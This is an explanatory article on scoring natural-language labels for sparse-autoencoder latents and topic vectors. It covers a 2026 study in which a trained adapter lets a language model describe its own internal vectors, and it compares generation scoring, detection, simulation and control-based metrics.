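# Scoring Generated Labels for Neural Network Features: Generation Scoring, Recall at One and Baselines

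## What is a feature label, and how can a model learn to write one?

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what one component of a neural network's internal activity represents, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "sarcasm". The components are lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, need labels for tens of thousands of components in a single model. People cannot write that many by hand, so language models write them, and the labels vary in quality.

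Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained a small add-on that lets a language model describe its own internal components. They trained it on existing labels, and the new descriptions scored higher than those labels. How much this result means depends on the scoring, and understanding the scoring requires some background on where the components and their existing labels come from.

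### Activation vectors and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token position as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Pepper and colleagues used in most of their experiments, has 32 layers and activation vectors with 4,096 entries. A single entry rarely means anything on its own. Researchers usually work from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the 4,096-dimensional space, and that a model represents many more concepts than the vector has entries, so their directions overlap.

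A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which the interpretability company published in 2024, gives the plain version. With x for the activation vector and z for the list of dictionary entries,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

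x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖z‖₁. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second, the sum of the absolute values in z, pushes most entries of z to exactly zero. Each entry of z is a latent, which many authors also call a feature. A latent is active on a token when its value there is above zero. The column of W_dec that belongs to a latent is its decoder direction: the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

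Suppose activation vectors had three entries instead of 4,096, the dictionary had five latents, and b_dec were zero. On the word "self" in a Python program the model might hold x = (2, 1.8, 2.4). If latent 1 has the decoder direction (1, 0, 0) and latent 4 has (0, 0.6, 0.8), then

x = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8),

and the SAE's output is z = (2, 0, 0, 3, 0). Latents 1 and 4 are active and the other three are silent. One might guess that latent 1 has to do with program code and latent 4 with the word "self", but nothing in the SAE's training attaches words to either of them. That is a separate job.

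Real dictionaries are larger and much sparser. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, lists a latent at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B whose label is about the word "self", particularly in object-oriented code. It is one of 32,768 latents in its dictionary and is active on 0.009% of tokens, or about one in 11,000. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) reports that the two SAEs most important to the central study typically have 91 latents active at once for the smaller model and 121 for the larger.

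### Where reference labels come from

The standard way to label a latent is to run a large corpus through the model, collect the passages where the latent is active, and ask a language model what a selection of those passages have in common. The answer becomes the latent's label. This is called automated interpretability, or auto-interp. In Goodfire's 2024 pipeline, each example consisted of the activating token and the tokens before it, the examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, and the language model was Anthropic's Claude. The "self" label above came from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. A label of this kind that comes with a dataset is a reference label, and it becomes a training label when someone uses it to train another system.

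Pepper and colleagues call these labels noisy and point out that the pipeline generates each one only once, from a single prompt containing a set of examples. If the examples are unrepresentative or the language model misidentifies what they have in common, no later step corrects the mistake.

Some of the errors are systematic. Goodfire found that many of the most influential latents are active on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark the structure of a chat. Claude typically described these latents as being about the token itself, but what mattered was the information the model stored there about the preceding context. Other labels are true but too vague to distinguish one latent from another. In Goodfire's data, latent 41101 and 50 other latents share the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet".

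There is some direct evidence on how often labels are wrong, although it is old and comes from a weak pipeline. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, compared Neuronpedia's labels for latents of the small model Gemma 2B with descriptions from their own method. They checked by hand 100 latents for which an automatic judge had found that the two disagreed. The Neuronpedia label was wrong in 48 cases by their more forgiving standard and in 35 by their stricter one. These are not error rates for the whole catalogue, since the sample contained only disagreements, and the people checking were comparing the labels with the output of their own method. Neuronpedia had also made those labels with GPT-3.5, from just a few of the strongest examples. Even so, the share of wrong labels in the sample is large enough to matter to anyone who treats reference labels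 as an answer key.

### Vectors with a known topic

A second kind of vector avoids part of this problem because the researcher decides in advance what the vector should represent. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained an "all caps" vector by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. The subtraction cancels what the two prompts share, so the resulting vector should mostly reflect the capitals.

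Pepper and colleagues applied the idea to about 50,000 topics from a Wikipedia list of essential articles. For each topic t they gave the model the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" and recorded the activation vector a(t) at layer 19. They took it at the last token before the model's answer would begin, a few positions after the topic's name. They then subtracted the average over all topics:

v(t) = a(t) − mean of a(s) over all topics s.

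The raw vectors for bananas and for the Riemann hypothesis have much in common because both come from a short request for information in the same chat format. The mean captures this common part, so subtracting the mean from each raw vector leaves a contrastive topic vector.

A latent's label is a hypothesis about something that the SAE's training happened to produce. For a topic vector, however, the researcher typed the topic into the prompt, so they know which topic a correct description should name. How completely v(t) encodes that topic is still an open question.

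### Injecting a vector into a prompt

Both kinds of vector can go to an explainer, which is any system that takes a vector and writes a label for it. In the central study, the explainer is the language model the vector came from. Pepper and colleagues built on SelfIE (Self-Interpretation of Embeddings) and Patchscopes, a more general framework for moving activations from one prompt into another.

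The prompt contains the question 'What is the meaning of "TOKEN"?' and the start of the model's reply, 'The meaning of "TOKEN" is "', which ends with an opening quotation mark. TOKEN is a placeholder. A language model first looks up an embedding for each token in a prompt, a vector of the same length as its activation vectors. The experimenters apply a transformation f to the vector under study and replace the placeholder's embedding with the result. Every later layer then processes the prompt as though the vector were a word. The model continues the reply until it produces a closing quotation mark, and the text between the opening and closing marks is the generated label.

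This procedure needs no activating examples, stored corpus or second, larger model. Kharlapenko and colleagues had already used a close variant on SAE latents, in which f multiplies the vector by a number called the injection scale. They found that it worked but was very sensitive to the scale, and that a badly chosen scale still produced fluent text. An unmodified vector might cause trouble because the model was trained to receive word embeddings at its input, and a decoder direction from layer 19 is a different kind of object, even though it has the right number of entries.

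### Adapters

Pepper and colleagues learned f from data. They call it an adapter and compared several forms. In the table, h is the vector to explain, scaled to length one, and d is its number of entries, here 4,096. The number α, the vector b and the matrices U, V and W are learned.

| Adapter | f(h) | Parameters at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | 0 |
| Scale only | αh | 1 |
| Scalar affine | αh + b | 4,097 |
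| Scalar affine plus low rank | αh + UVᵀh + b | 36,865 at rank 4; 528,385 at rank 64 |
| Low rank only | UVᵀh + b | 36,864 at rank 4; 528,384 at rank 64 |
| Full-rank affine | Wh + b | 16,781,312 |

The scalar affine adapter multiplies every vector by the same factor α and adds the same bias vector b, which accounts for most of the adapter's effect. For any two inputs, the outputs differ by α(h₁ − h₂), so if the model writes different labels for them, the difference has to come from the vectors and from what the model does with them. The adapter can therefore memorise almost nothing about particular training examples.

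The low-rank term relaxes this a little. Vᵀh measures the input along r learned directions, where r is the rank, and U turns those r measurements into a correction. The αh term passes the rest of the input through intact, and without it everything outside the r directions is lost. A full-rank matrix W can map each direction to any other, but it needs nearly 17 million parameters.

Which form works best depends on the vectors. On SAE latents the full-rank adapter overfitted badly. Its loss fell to 0.64 on the training pairs but only to 1.743 on unseen pairs, where the combination of scalar affine and rank 64 reached 1.619. Pepper and colleagues describe the full-rank result as in effect a lookup table. On topic vectors the same form gave the lowest loss on unseen pairs. The number of labels does not explain the difference. Each topic has many labels and each latent has one, but with a single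 label per topic the full-rank adapter still improved throughout training, and with six labels per latent it still overfitted before the end of its first pass through the data. Pepper and colleagues prefer a geometric explanation. More than 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in roughly 200 dimensions, whereas the latents' decoder directions spread over nearly all 4,096, which gives a large matrix many more independent directions in which to store individual answers. The main topic result therefore comes from a full-rank adapter, and the results on latents come mostly from the two scalar affine forms.

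### Training

Training data consists of pairs (h, y), a vector and its label. For each pair, the training procedure injects f(h) at the placeholder and places the label y after the opening quotation mark. The model assigns a probability to each token of the label, given the prompt and the label tokens before it. With n tokens in the label, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | prompt with f(h), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

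the cross-entropy averaged over the label's tokens. The optimiser changes the adapter's parameters to lower L, and the language model stays frozen throughout. A closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn token follow every training label, so the adapter also comes to favour a single description that then stops.

On unseen latents from one of the datasets, injecting h unchanged gave a loss of 4.834, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.8% for each correct token. The scalar affine adapter lowered the loss to 1.787, raising that probability to about 17%.

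L measures how probable the training label's wording is. The procedure never checks whether the label correctly describes the latent, so a wrong label influences the adapter as much as a right one.

One could also train the language model itself. Li, Guo and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), and tens of thousands of example explanations were enough for the fine-tuned models to handle new queries. They also found that a model fine-tuned to explain its own computations generally did better than a different model given the same task, even when the other model was considerably more capable. Pepper and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the model being studied, so an explanation may reflect the fine-tuning and not the original model. This is less of a concern when the model is frozen and an adapter adds only 4,097 numbers, but an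 adapter can also produce plausible text that depends little on the vector.

### The three datasets

The first dataset comes from Goodfire's SAEs. It has 45,418 decoder directions from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 61,521 from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with one auto-interp label. Goodfire had removed latents that were harmful or never active, about 30% of them from the 8B model's SAE and 3.5% from the 70B model's, which probably explains most of the difference between the two counts.

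Llama Scope, the second, is a public collection of SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with labels from Neuronpedia. Pepper and colleagues used its dictionaries of about 32,000 and 131,000 latents per layer, and combined the two layer 19 dictionaries when they compared adapter forms. The SAEs were made for the base model, but Pepper and colleagues applied them to the instruction-tuned version because earlier studies had found that base-model SAEs usually work on instruction-tuned models too.

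The third dataset contains 49,637 topic vectors after filtering. Each has 6 to 20 descriptions written by a language model, for a total of about 840,000 vector-label pairs. In an online summary of the work, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) report using 44,673 topics for training and holding back 4,964 for validation. Building this dataset requires only the model itself and no SAE, so they could repeat the topic experiments on four Qwen-2.5 models, for which no good public SAEs existed.

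For latent 41101, one of the 51 with the label about completing a code snippet, a trained adapter that had not seen the latent in training produced "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". The new label is much more specific than the reference and shares almost no words with it. The adapter has invented a detail if the reference is right, but it may have found something the labelling model missed if the reference is only a vague summary of a few passages. Comparing the two labels cannot show which explanation is correct, so the new label has to be tested against the latent itself.

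## How does generation scoring test a label?

Generation scoring checks whether new text that fits a label activates the latent, as it should if the label is correct. A language model writes several short texts to match the label, with no other information about the latent. The experimenters then run those texts through the model under study and look for activity in the latent. The test needs no stored examples of activating text, so it suits an explainer that starts from a vector alone.

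### Origins

Pepper and colleagues took the method from a post that Caden Juang and three colleagues published in July 2024 on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. The post is mostly about other ways of scoring labels, but Juang and colleagues also tried generation scoring on 300 labels for latents of GPT-2, a small early language model. For each label, a model wrote ten examples that should activate the latent. For a significant fraction of the labels, the examples failed to do so. Juang and colleagues suggested that the model writing the examples may have been too weak, or that the labels may have left out context that the latents depend on. They did not find out which mattered more, and only the missing context would be a fault in the labels.

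The idea is older than the name. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, scored explanations of any function f that turns a text into a number, such as a latent's average activation over the text. For each candidate explanation, GPT-3 wrote ten sentences related to it and ten unrelated ones. The score was

mean f(related text) − mean f(unrelated text),

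in units of the standard deviation of f on ordinary text.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method on 54 artificial functions whose correct explanations they knew. Each function returned high values for text close to a chosen phrase, such as "related to math". The method proposed five explanations per function and kept the one with the highest score. It recovered the correct explanation 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a version without the scoring step, and explanations with higher scores were more often correct. When a smaller model, LLaMA-2 13B, wrote the sentences instead of GPT-3, the method recovered the correct explanation 85% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. These results are fairly direct evidence that labels with good scores tend to be correct. However, the functions were easy cases because each was designed to respond to a single concept, and many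 latents do not.

### What the test can miss

Juang and colleagues use the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is "the word 'stop'". Given that label, a model might write "The bus stop is around the corner" or "Please stop at the gate". Neither sentence activates the latent, so the label rightly gets a low score for being too broad.

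Now suppose the label is "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". Every text generated from it will contain something like "Don't stop now" and activate the latent, so the label will score 100%. But the label leaves out "won't stop", which also activates the latent. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label. Generation scoring estimates only precision, so a label with very poor recall can still score 100%.

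The estimate of precision also depends on what the model writing the texts tends to produce. Juang and colleagues point out that, given the broad label, a model might write only sentences with "don't". The broad label would then score well by luck, even though "won't" was never tested. Ten texts sample what one model tends to write for a label, which may be a small part of what the label covers.

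*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a real latent with a similar problem. It is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt", but its label was simply "belt". A model writing about belts will mostly produce text about clothing, which does not activate the latent. The same label does well in detection scoring, where a judge model only has to recognise activating passages among stored ones.

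### The protocol, step by step

Pepper and colleagues' version runs as follows.

1. The model under study receives an ordinary text prompt, with no injected vector. A system message asks it for extremely short example conversations between a user and an assistant, and the request itself is for a "VERY SHORT conversation which exhibits" the label.
2. The model writes the conversation at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. At each step it draws the next token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%, and a temperature below 1 tilts the draw towards the likelier ones. Repeated runs therefore give different conversations.
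3. A script converts the result into the model's real chat format. When the model gets the requested layout wrong, which happened in 0.04% of cases, the script treats the whole output as one message from the assistant.
4. The model processes the finished conversation in a single forward pass, meaning one run through its layers without writing anything further. The SAE computes the latent's activation at every token.
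5. The script discards the activations at the first token, a special marker that opens every text.
6. If the latent is above zero at any remaining token, the conversation is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss.

Step 5 excludes the opening marker because the Llama Scope SAEs were not trained on it and produce many spurious activations there. Every conversation begins with the marker, so without this step an affected latent would register a hit on every text, whatever the label, and its score would be meaningless. The chat format also inserts other special tokens into each conversation, which step 5 does not exclude. A latent that is reliably active on one of them would still score 100% with any label.

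Let z(x, t) be the latent's activation at token t of text x, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the texts written from one label. Then

hit(x) = 1 if z(x, t) > 0 for some t ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

hit rate = (1/n) Σ hit(xᵢ).

Coverage describes a whole set of M latents:

coverage = (1/M) Σ cⱼ, where cⱼ = 1 if at least one text for latent j is a hit, and 0 otherwise.

If three latents have ten texts each and get 10, 1 and 0 hits, the average hit rate is 37% and the coverage, the share of latents with at least one hit, is 67%. Coverage is the more lenient measure, especially as Pepper and colleagues apply it. Each method supplies six candidate labels per latent, and they count the latent as covered if any of the six leads to a hit. The hit rates in their main comparisons come from a single label, which they choose beforehand and test on fresh texts.

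### Latent 41101

Latent 41101 shares its vague reference label with 50 other latents. Pepper and colleagues tested that label, three labels from the untrained baseline, and three from a trained adapter. The baseline injects the vector at a hand-set scale with no adapter. Only part of each longer label is shown here, and the label without quotation marks is a paraphrase.

| Source | Injection scale | Label | Hit rate |
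|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | – | "The assistant should complete a code snippet" | 2% |
| Untrained baseline | 1 | "a small hill or mound of earth" … | 0% |
| Untrained baseline | 2 | "a device or system that detects and reports a specific event" … | 17% |
| Untrained baseline | 3 | "a formal meeting or gathering" … | 3% |
| Trained adapter | 1 | "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" | 100% |
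| Trained adapter | 2 | Code that sets up a new callback or event handler | 98% |
| Trained adapter | 3 | "The code that defines the event handling function" … | 100% |

An event handler is code that runs when something happens, such as a click on a button. Most short conversations about completing a code snippet will not contain one, which would explain why the reference label scores so low even though it isn't false. It has the same fault as "the word 'stop'". The label about a device that reports events probably scores 17% because it is close to the right idea but in the wrong setting.

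Pepper and colleagues conclude that the adapter's labels "faithfully characterize when the latent fires". The hit rates support only the narrower claim that conversations about event handlers activate the latent. The latent could also be active on timers, or on any function passed to another function, without changing the scores. The reference label's 2% does rule out a latent that is active on code in general.

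Pepper and colleagues describe this example as "cherry-picked but not unique", and they counted similar cases. Among 4,541 latents of Goodfire's SAE for the 8B model that they had kept out of training, 30 (0.7%) showed what they call extreme improvement, meaning that the reference label and its paraphrases all scored 0 out of 10 while at least one generated label scored 10. The count for Llama Scope was 87 out of 3,243 (2.7%). Pepper and colleagues do not report how often a reference label scored 10 and every generated label scored 0, so these counts alone cannot show which kind of label is better overall.

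Ten texts are enough to establish a contrast this large, but too few for finer comparisons on a single latent. A label with a true hit rate of 26% has about a one in twenty chance of scoring 0 out of 10, and at a true rate of 50% the standard error is 16 percentage points. Averages over thousands of latents are much more precise.

### What counts as a hit

The hit rule does not depend on how strongly the latent is active or how many tokens it is active on. Pepper and colleagues chose it because no single numerical threshold would suit all latents. Some reach far higher values than others, and a latent may be active on a single token or over a long stretch.

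A drawback of the hit rule is that a weak activation on one comma counts as much as strong activity throughout a text. In EleutherAI's data, weak activations tended to have less to do with the concept that a latent otherwise seemed to represent. For a latent that stands for a broad topic, such as cooking, one active word in a whole recipe would be poor support for the label, but it would still count as a hit.

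A threshold can instead depend on the latent. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten sentences from each label and counted a success only when the latent's activation exceeded half of the highest value Neuronpedia had on record for it. They took this measure, generative accuracy, from *SAGE* (2025), which introduced a system of cooperating language-model agents for explaining latents. The threshold excludes weak activations, but it is too low when the recorded maximum is far below what the latent can reach. For one latent of Llama-3.1-8B, the highest activation on record was 2.969, but a sentence written from one of the *SAEExplainer* labels reached 12.44. The threshold for that latent was therefore about 1.5, or 12% of the activation that sentence produced.

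### Hits by chance

A latent can also be active on a text for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction p of all tokens, and suppose, for simplicity, that each token is independent of the others. The chance that a text of T tokens contains at least one active token is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

For a conversation of 60 tokens, this gives the following chances.

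| Share of tokens on which the latent is active | Chance of a hit in one text | Chance of at least one hit in ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 45% |
| 0.009% | 0.5% | 5% |

The last row shows the activation rate of the latent for the word "self" on Neuronpedia. An average latent in Goodfire's SAE for the 8B model is probably nearer the middle row. About 91 of its roughly 65,000 latents are active on each token, so the average latent is active on 0.14% of tokens and has an 8% chance of a hit per text. A few very active latents raise that average, so most latents will have a lower rate.

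EleutherAI's post describes an extreme case, a latent in the small model Pythia that is active on many kinds of function words and punctuation marks. The text that activates it has no visible theme. The best clue to its role is that it makes the model more likely to output words like "she" and "her". Nearly any English sentence would activate this latent, so nearly any label would get a perfect hit rate.

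The calculation can be too high because real tokens are not independent, and activity often comes in runs. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens but always for ten in a row, a 60-token text has about a 7% chance of including part of a run, compared with 45% if tokens were independent. The calculation can also be too low, since the texts are all short conversations with an assistant, and a latent connected with politeness or the chat format may be much more active there than in the corpus used to measure its frequency.

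Chance hits distort comparisons between labels less than they distort the scores themselves. Let h be the share of texts that activate the latent because of the label, and let c be the chance of a hit on any other text. The observed hit rate is then h + (1 − h)c, and the rates of two labels for the same latent differ by (h₁ − h₂)(1 − c). If c is 45%, labels with h values of 80% and 40% would show hit rates of 89% and 67%. The better label still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 22. Coverage reported without a comparison lacks this protection, because a single chance hit is enough to count a latent as covered.

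This argument assumes that c is the same for both labels, which is false if one explainer's labels lead to longer or more varied texts. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, suspected a similar effect in their own results, suggesting that a longer, more detailed description may be more likely to produce a sentence with at least one activating token.

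### Control texts

The remedy is to measure the chance rate by running the latent on text unrelated to its label. Several published metrics do this, and they differ mainly in where the control text comes from.

In Gur-Arieh et al.'s input-based evaluation, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five neutral ones. Each sentence is scored by the highest activation at any of its tokens, and the label passes if the first five have the higher mean score. This test is easy to pass, because if the latent doesn't activate on the neutral sentences, one weak activation in one of the other five is enough. Gur-Arieh et al. acknowledge that the pass-or-fail rule may be too simple. He et al. applied this test and their own stricter threshold, half of the latent's recorded maximum activation, to Neuronpedia's standard labels for latents at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They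 found that 63% of the labels passed the test, but only 21% of the sentences written from the labels reached the stricter threshold.

Neutral sentences written by a model have a further weakness, because the model has to avoid the very concept it has just read about. Puri and colleagues compare this to being told not to think about pink elephants. Juang and colleagues had likewise found models unreliable at writing negations, and Singh and colleagues had suggested using samples from a general corpus instead. Puri and colleagues do exactly that. Their metric, called clarity, compares texts written from the label with random passages of natural text. If P is the probability that a text written from the label activates the latent more strongly than a random passage, then

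clarity = |2P − 1|,

which is 0 when the two sets look alike and 1 when they separate perfectly. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of labels written in a structured language, uses the same metric.

If ties count as half, as is usual, and the latent is equally strong on both kinds of text whenever it is active, then clarity, 2P − 1, equals the hit rate on the label's texts minus the hit rate on random text. A label with a hit rate of 60% gets a clarity of 0.54 if the chance rate is 6%, but only 0.15 if the chance rate is 45%. Stronger activations on the label's texts raise the score further, so clarity also uses some of the information that a simple hit discards. By this measure, Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma-2-2B were mediocre. They averaged 0.43 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.29 for one of about 65,000, whose latents are presumably more specific and harder to capture in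 a short label.

Testing a latent on random passages shows whether it is active on almost any text. But these passages come from web pages, books and code, while the label's texts are short pieces written by a language model, so the two sets differ in more than subject. A stricter control has the same model write texts for another latent's label, using the same prompt and format, so that only the label changes.

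*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports this control for neurons, the individual units of a network, in GPT-2 XL. The method under test gives each neuron five labels. The score is the probability that text written from a label activates the neuron more strongly than control text, so 0.5 is chance level. The neurons' own labels averaged 0.65, and labels reassigned at random from other neurons averaged 0.52. When only the best of the five labels counted, the neurons' own labels rose to 0.85, but the reassigned ones rose to 0.65. The best of five reassigned labels therefore scored as well as a neuron's own labels did on average. Any method that produces several candidates and keeps the best needs a control that goes through the same selection.

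Pepper and colleagues report neither kind of control, but some of their results happen to serve as one. Texts about small hills and formal meetings activated latent 41101 in 0% and 3% of cases, so chance explains almost none of its 98 to 100% hit rates. Chance also explains little in the 30 and 87 cases of extreme improvement, because those latents were inactive on all ten texts for every wording of their reference labels, which would not have happened if they were active on nearly any text. For the other latents, the chance rate is unknown. Data from He and colleagues suggest that it is low for Llama Scope. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, sentences written to match Neuronpedia's labels reached an average peak activation of 4.56, and unrelated sentences reached 0.02. An average that close to zero can include few strong chance activations, but it could include a fair number of weak ones, and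 each of those would count as a hit under Pepper and colleagues' rule.

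## Why do generation scoring and detection scoring prefer different labels?

Generation scoring tests a label on newly generated text. The other common tests use passages from a corpus for which the experimenters already have the latent's activations, and a label does well if it helps a judge language model predict those activations. On average, trained adapters at least matched the reference labels on both kinds of test, but for a single latent, the best-scoring label often differs between the two. In the most extreme cases, which occur in both directions, a label gets a near-perfect score on one kind of test and zero on the other.

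### Tests on stored text

OpenAI researchers introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to test explanations of neurons. The judge reads a label and a passage, and predicts how active the unit is at each token. If aₜ is the real activation at token t and sₜ the predicted one, with means ā and s̄, the score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²),

which is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations and near 0 when the two are unrelated. Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed tests that need only yes-or-no answers and cost about a thirtieth as much as token-by-token simulation.

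Detection scoring tests whether a label identifies the right kind of passage. The judge sees the label and several short passages, and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each one. Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right words. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marks are on the activating tokens in some passages and on other tokens in the rest.

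Researchers usually summarise the answers as balanced accuracy or F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the activating passages that the judge accepts and the non-activating passages that it rejects. F1 combines precision P, here the share of accepted passages that really are activating, with recall R, the share of activating passages that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Take the latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test has ten activating passages, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten random passages, one of which mentions a bus stop. A judge that applies each label perfectly would produce these results.

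| Label | Activating passages accepted | Other passages accepted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The broad label scores clearly higher in detection scoring, but the narrower one would score higher in generation scoring, which estimates only precision. Neither label is right, and each test penalizes a different mistake only lightly.

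### How closely the stored-text tests agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels for latents of Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. On a smaller set, the correlations with simulation rose somewhat when Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the simulation, so these figures depend partly on the judges available in 2024.

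Two examples show where the differences come from. One label described verbs that connect a subject to further details, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could tell that a marked "is" fitted the description, but 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it was easier to recognise a marked web address than to predict which part of it would activate the latent.

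This comparison did not include generation scoring. Even a high correlation would not answer this question, because the 800 labels belonged to different latents. Some latents are easier to describe than others, which raises or lowers all the scores for a latent together. Scores from two tests could therefore correlate well across latents even if the top-scoring label among six for one latent differed between the tests.

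Pepper and colleagues had to make that second kind of choice. They ran detection with Paulo and colleagues' released software on passages stored in Neuronpedia, and used the model under study as the judge. Neuronpedia had no suitable passages for Goodfire's SAE for the 8B model, so the detection results cover only Llama Scope and the 70B model.

### Recognising text and producing it

Detection scoring requires a judge to recognise activating text, while generation scoring requires a model to produce it. Researchers commonly match detection with recall and generation with precision, as *Semantic Regexes* does. By this reasoning, overly narrow labels lose points on detection because they miss activating passages in the stored text, and overly broad labels lose points on generation because they lead to text outside the latent's range.

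*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of why neither recall nor precision is enough alone. A neuron responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, since everything that activates the neuron is an animal, but a precision of 0.5. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. The correct label, "pet", is perfect on both measures, so it ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" on precision.

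Detection corresponds only loosely to recall, however, because it also tests non-activating passages, and F1 includes precision. Even so, a broad label usually loses little score for its false positives, because experimenters choose passages so that activating ones are much more common in the test than in ordinary text. If a latent is active in 0.1% of all passages, and its label fits all of those and 1% of the others, then only about 9% of the passages in ordinary text that fit the label would activate the latent. In a test with equal numbers of activating and random non-activating passages, the same label has an expected precision of 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 99%, and an F1 above 0.99.

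EleutherAI's post on scoring methods had already called random counterexamples a weak test of precision and proposed taking counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, argues for a related test after finding how often labels repeat. Of the 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand in two small models, 101 had the label "plural nouns". A detection score of 0.95 for one of these latents would not show that the label fits it any better than the other 100. In McCann's test, the judge compares a passage that activates only the latent in question with one that activates only a similar latent. A label equally true of both would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet run the test with a judge model. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines another problem, which is that stored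 passages can contain cues that allow a good score without the label.

Generation scoring is also only a loose measure of precision. The hit rate measures precision over the texts that one model writes, and it also depends on whether the label works as an instruction. If a label quotes a phrase, the model can simply put that phrase in the conversation. The result is a hit if the latent responds to one of those words, even if the label poorly describes when the latent is active.

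The two kinds of test also disagree about labels that don't come from adapters. Puri and colleagues compared two sets of labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first from an explainer that other researchers had fine-tuned for high simulation scores and the second from a pipeline that summarised the most activating passages. The first set did slightly better on clarity, which uses generated text, and the second did considerably better on two measures that use stored text. This result fits the simple scheme poorly. EleutherAI had argued that simulation favours recall, so one would expect labels tuned for simulation to do better on stored text.

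### The core and periphery account

Pepper and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the structure of the latents. In their account, a typical latent has a core of concepts that activate it strongly and a periphery of related concepts that activate it less reliably. A label that covers much of the periphery scores well in detection because it matches more of the activating passages while adding few false alarms. A label that names a core concept scores well in generation because texts about the core are the most likely to activate the latent.

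Their evidence comes from 1,000 latents of Goodfire's SAE for the 70B model. The adapter wrote six labels for each latent at six injection scales. Pepper and colleagues selected the label with the best detection F1, ℓ_det, and separately the one with the best hit rate (HR), ℓ_gen. They then measured how far the tests disagreed:

Δ = [F1(ℓ_det) − F1(ℓ_gen)] + [HR(ℓ_gen) − HR(ℓ_det)].

Δ is 0, apart from noise between scoring runs, when the same label wins both times, and its maximum is 2. They computed Δ for two adapters, the scalar affine one and the one with a low-rank term, and published the five latents with the largest Δ for each. Three of the ten pairs are below, with one label shortened.

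| Latent | Selected by | Injection scale | Label | Detection F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6603 | Detection | 2.1 | "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 6603 | Generation | 1.3 | "Windows operating system release history and timeline" | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10243 | Detection | 0.5 | "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" | 0.95 | 0.00 |
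| 10243 | Generation | 1.3 | "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 3505 | Detection | 2.1 | "Someone's identity, abilities, or characteristics are being described" … | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 3505 | Generation | 5.5 | "My existence or presence is" | 0.00 | 1.00 |

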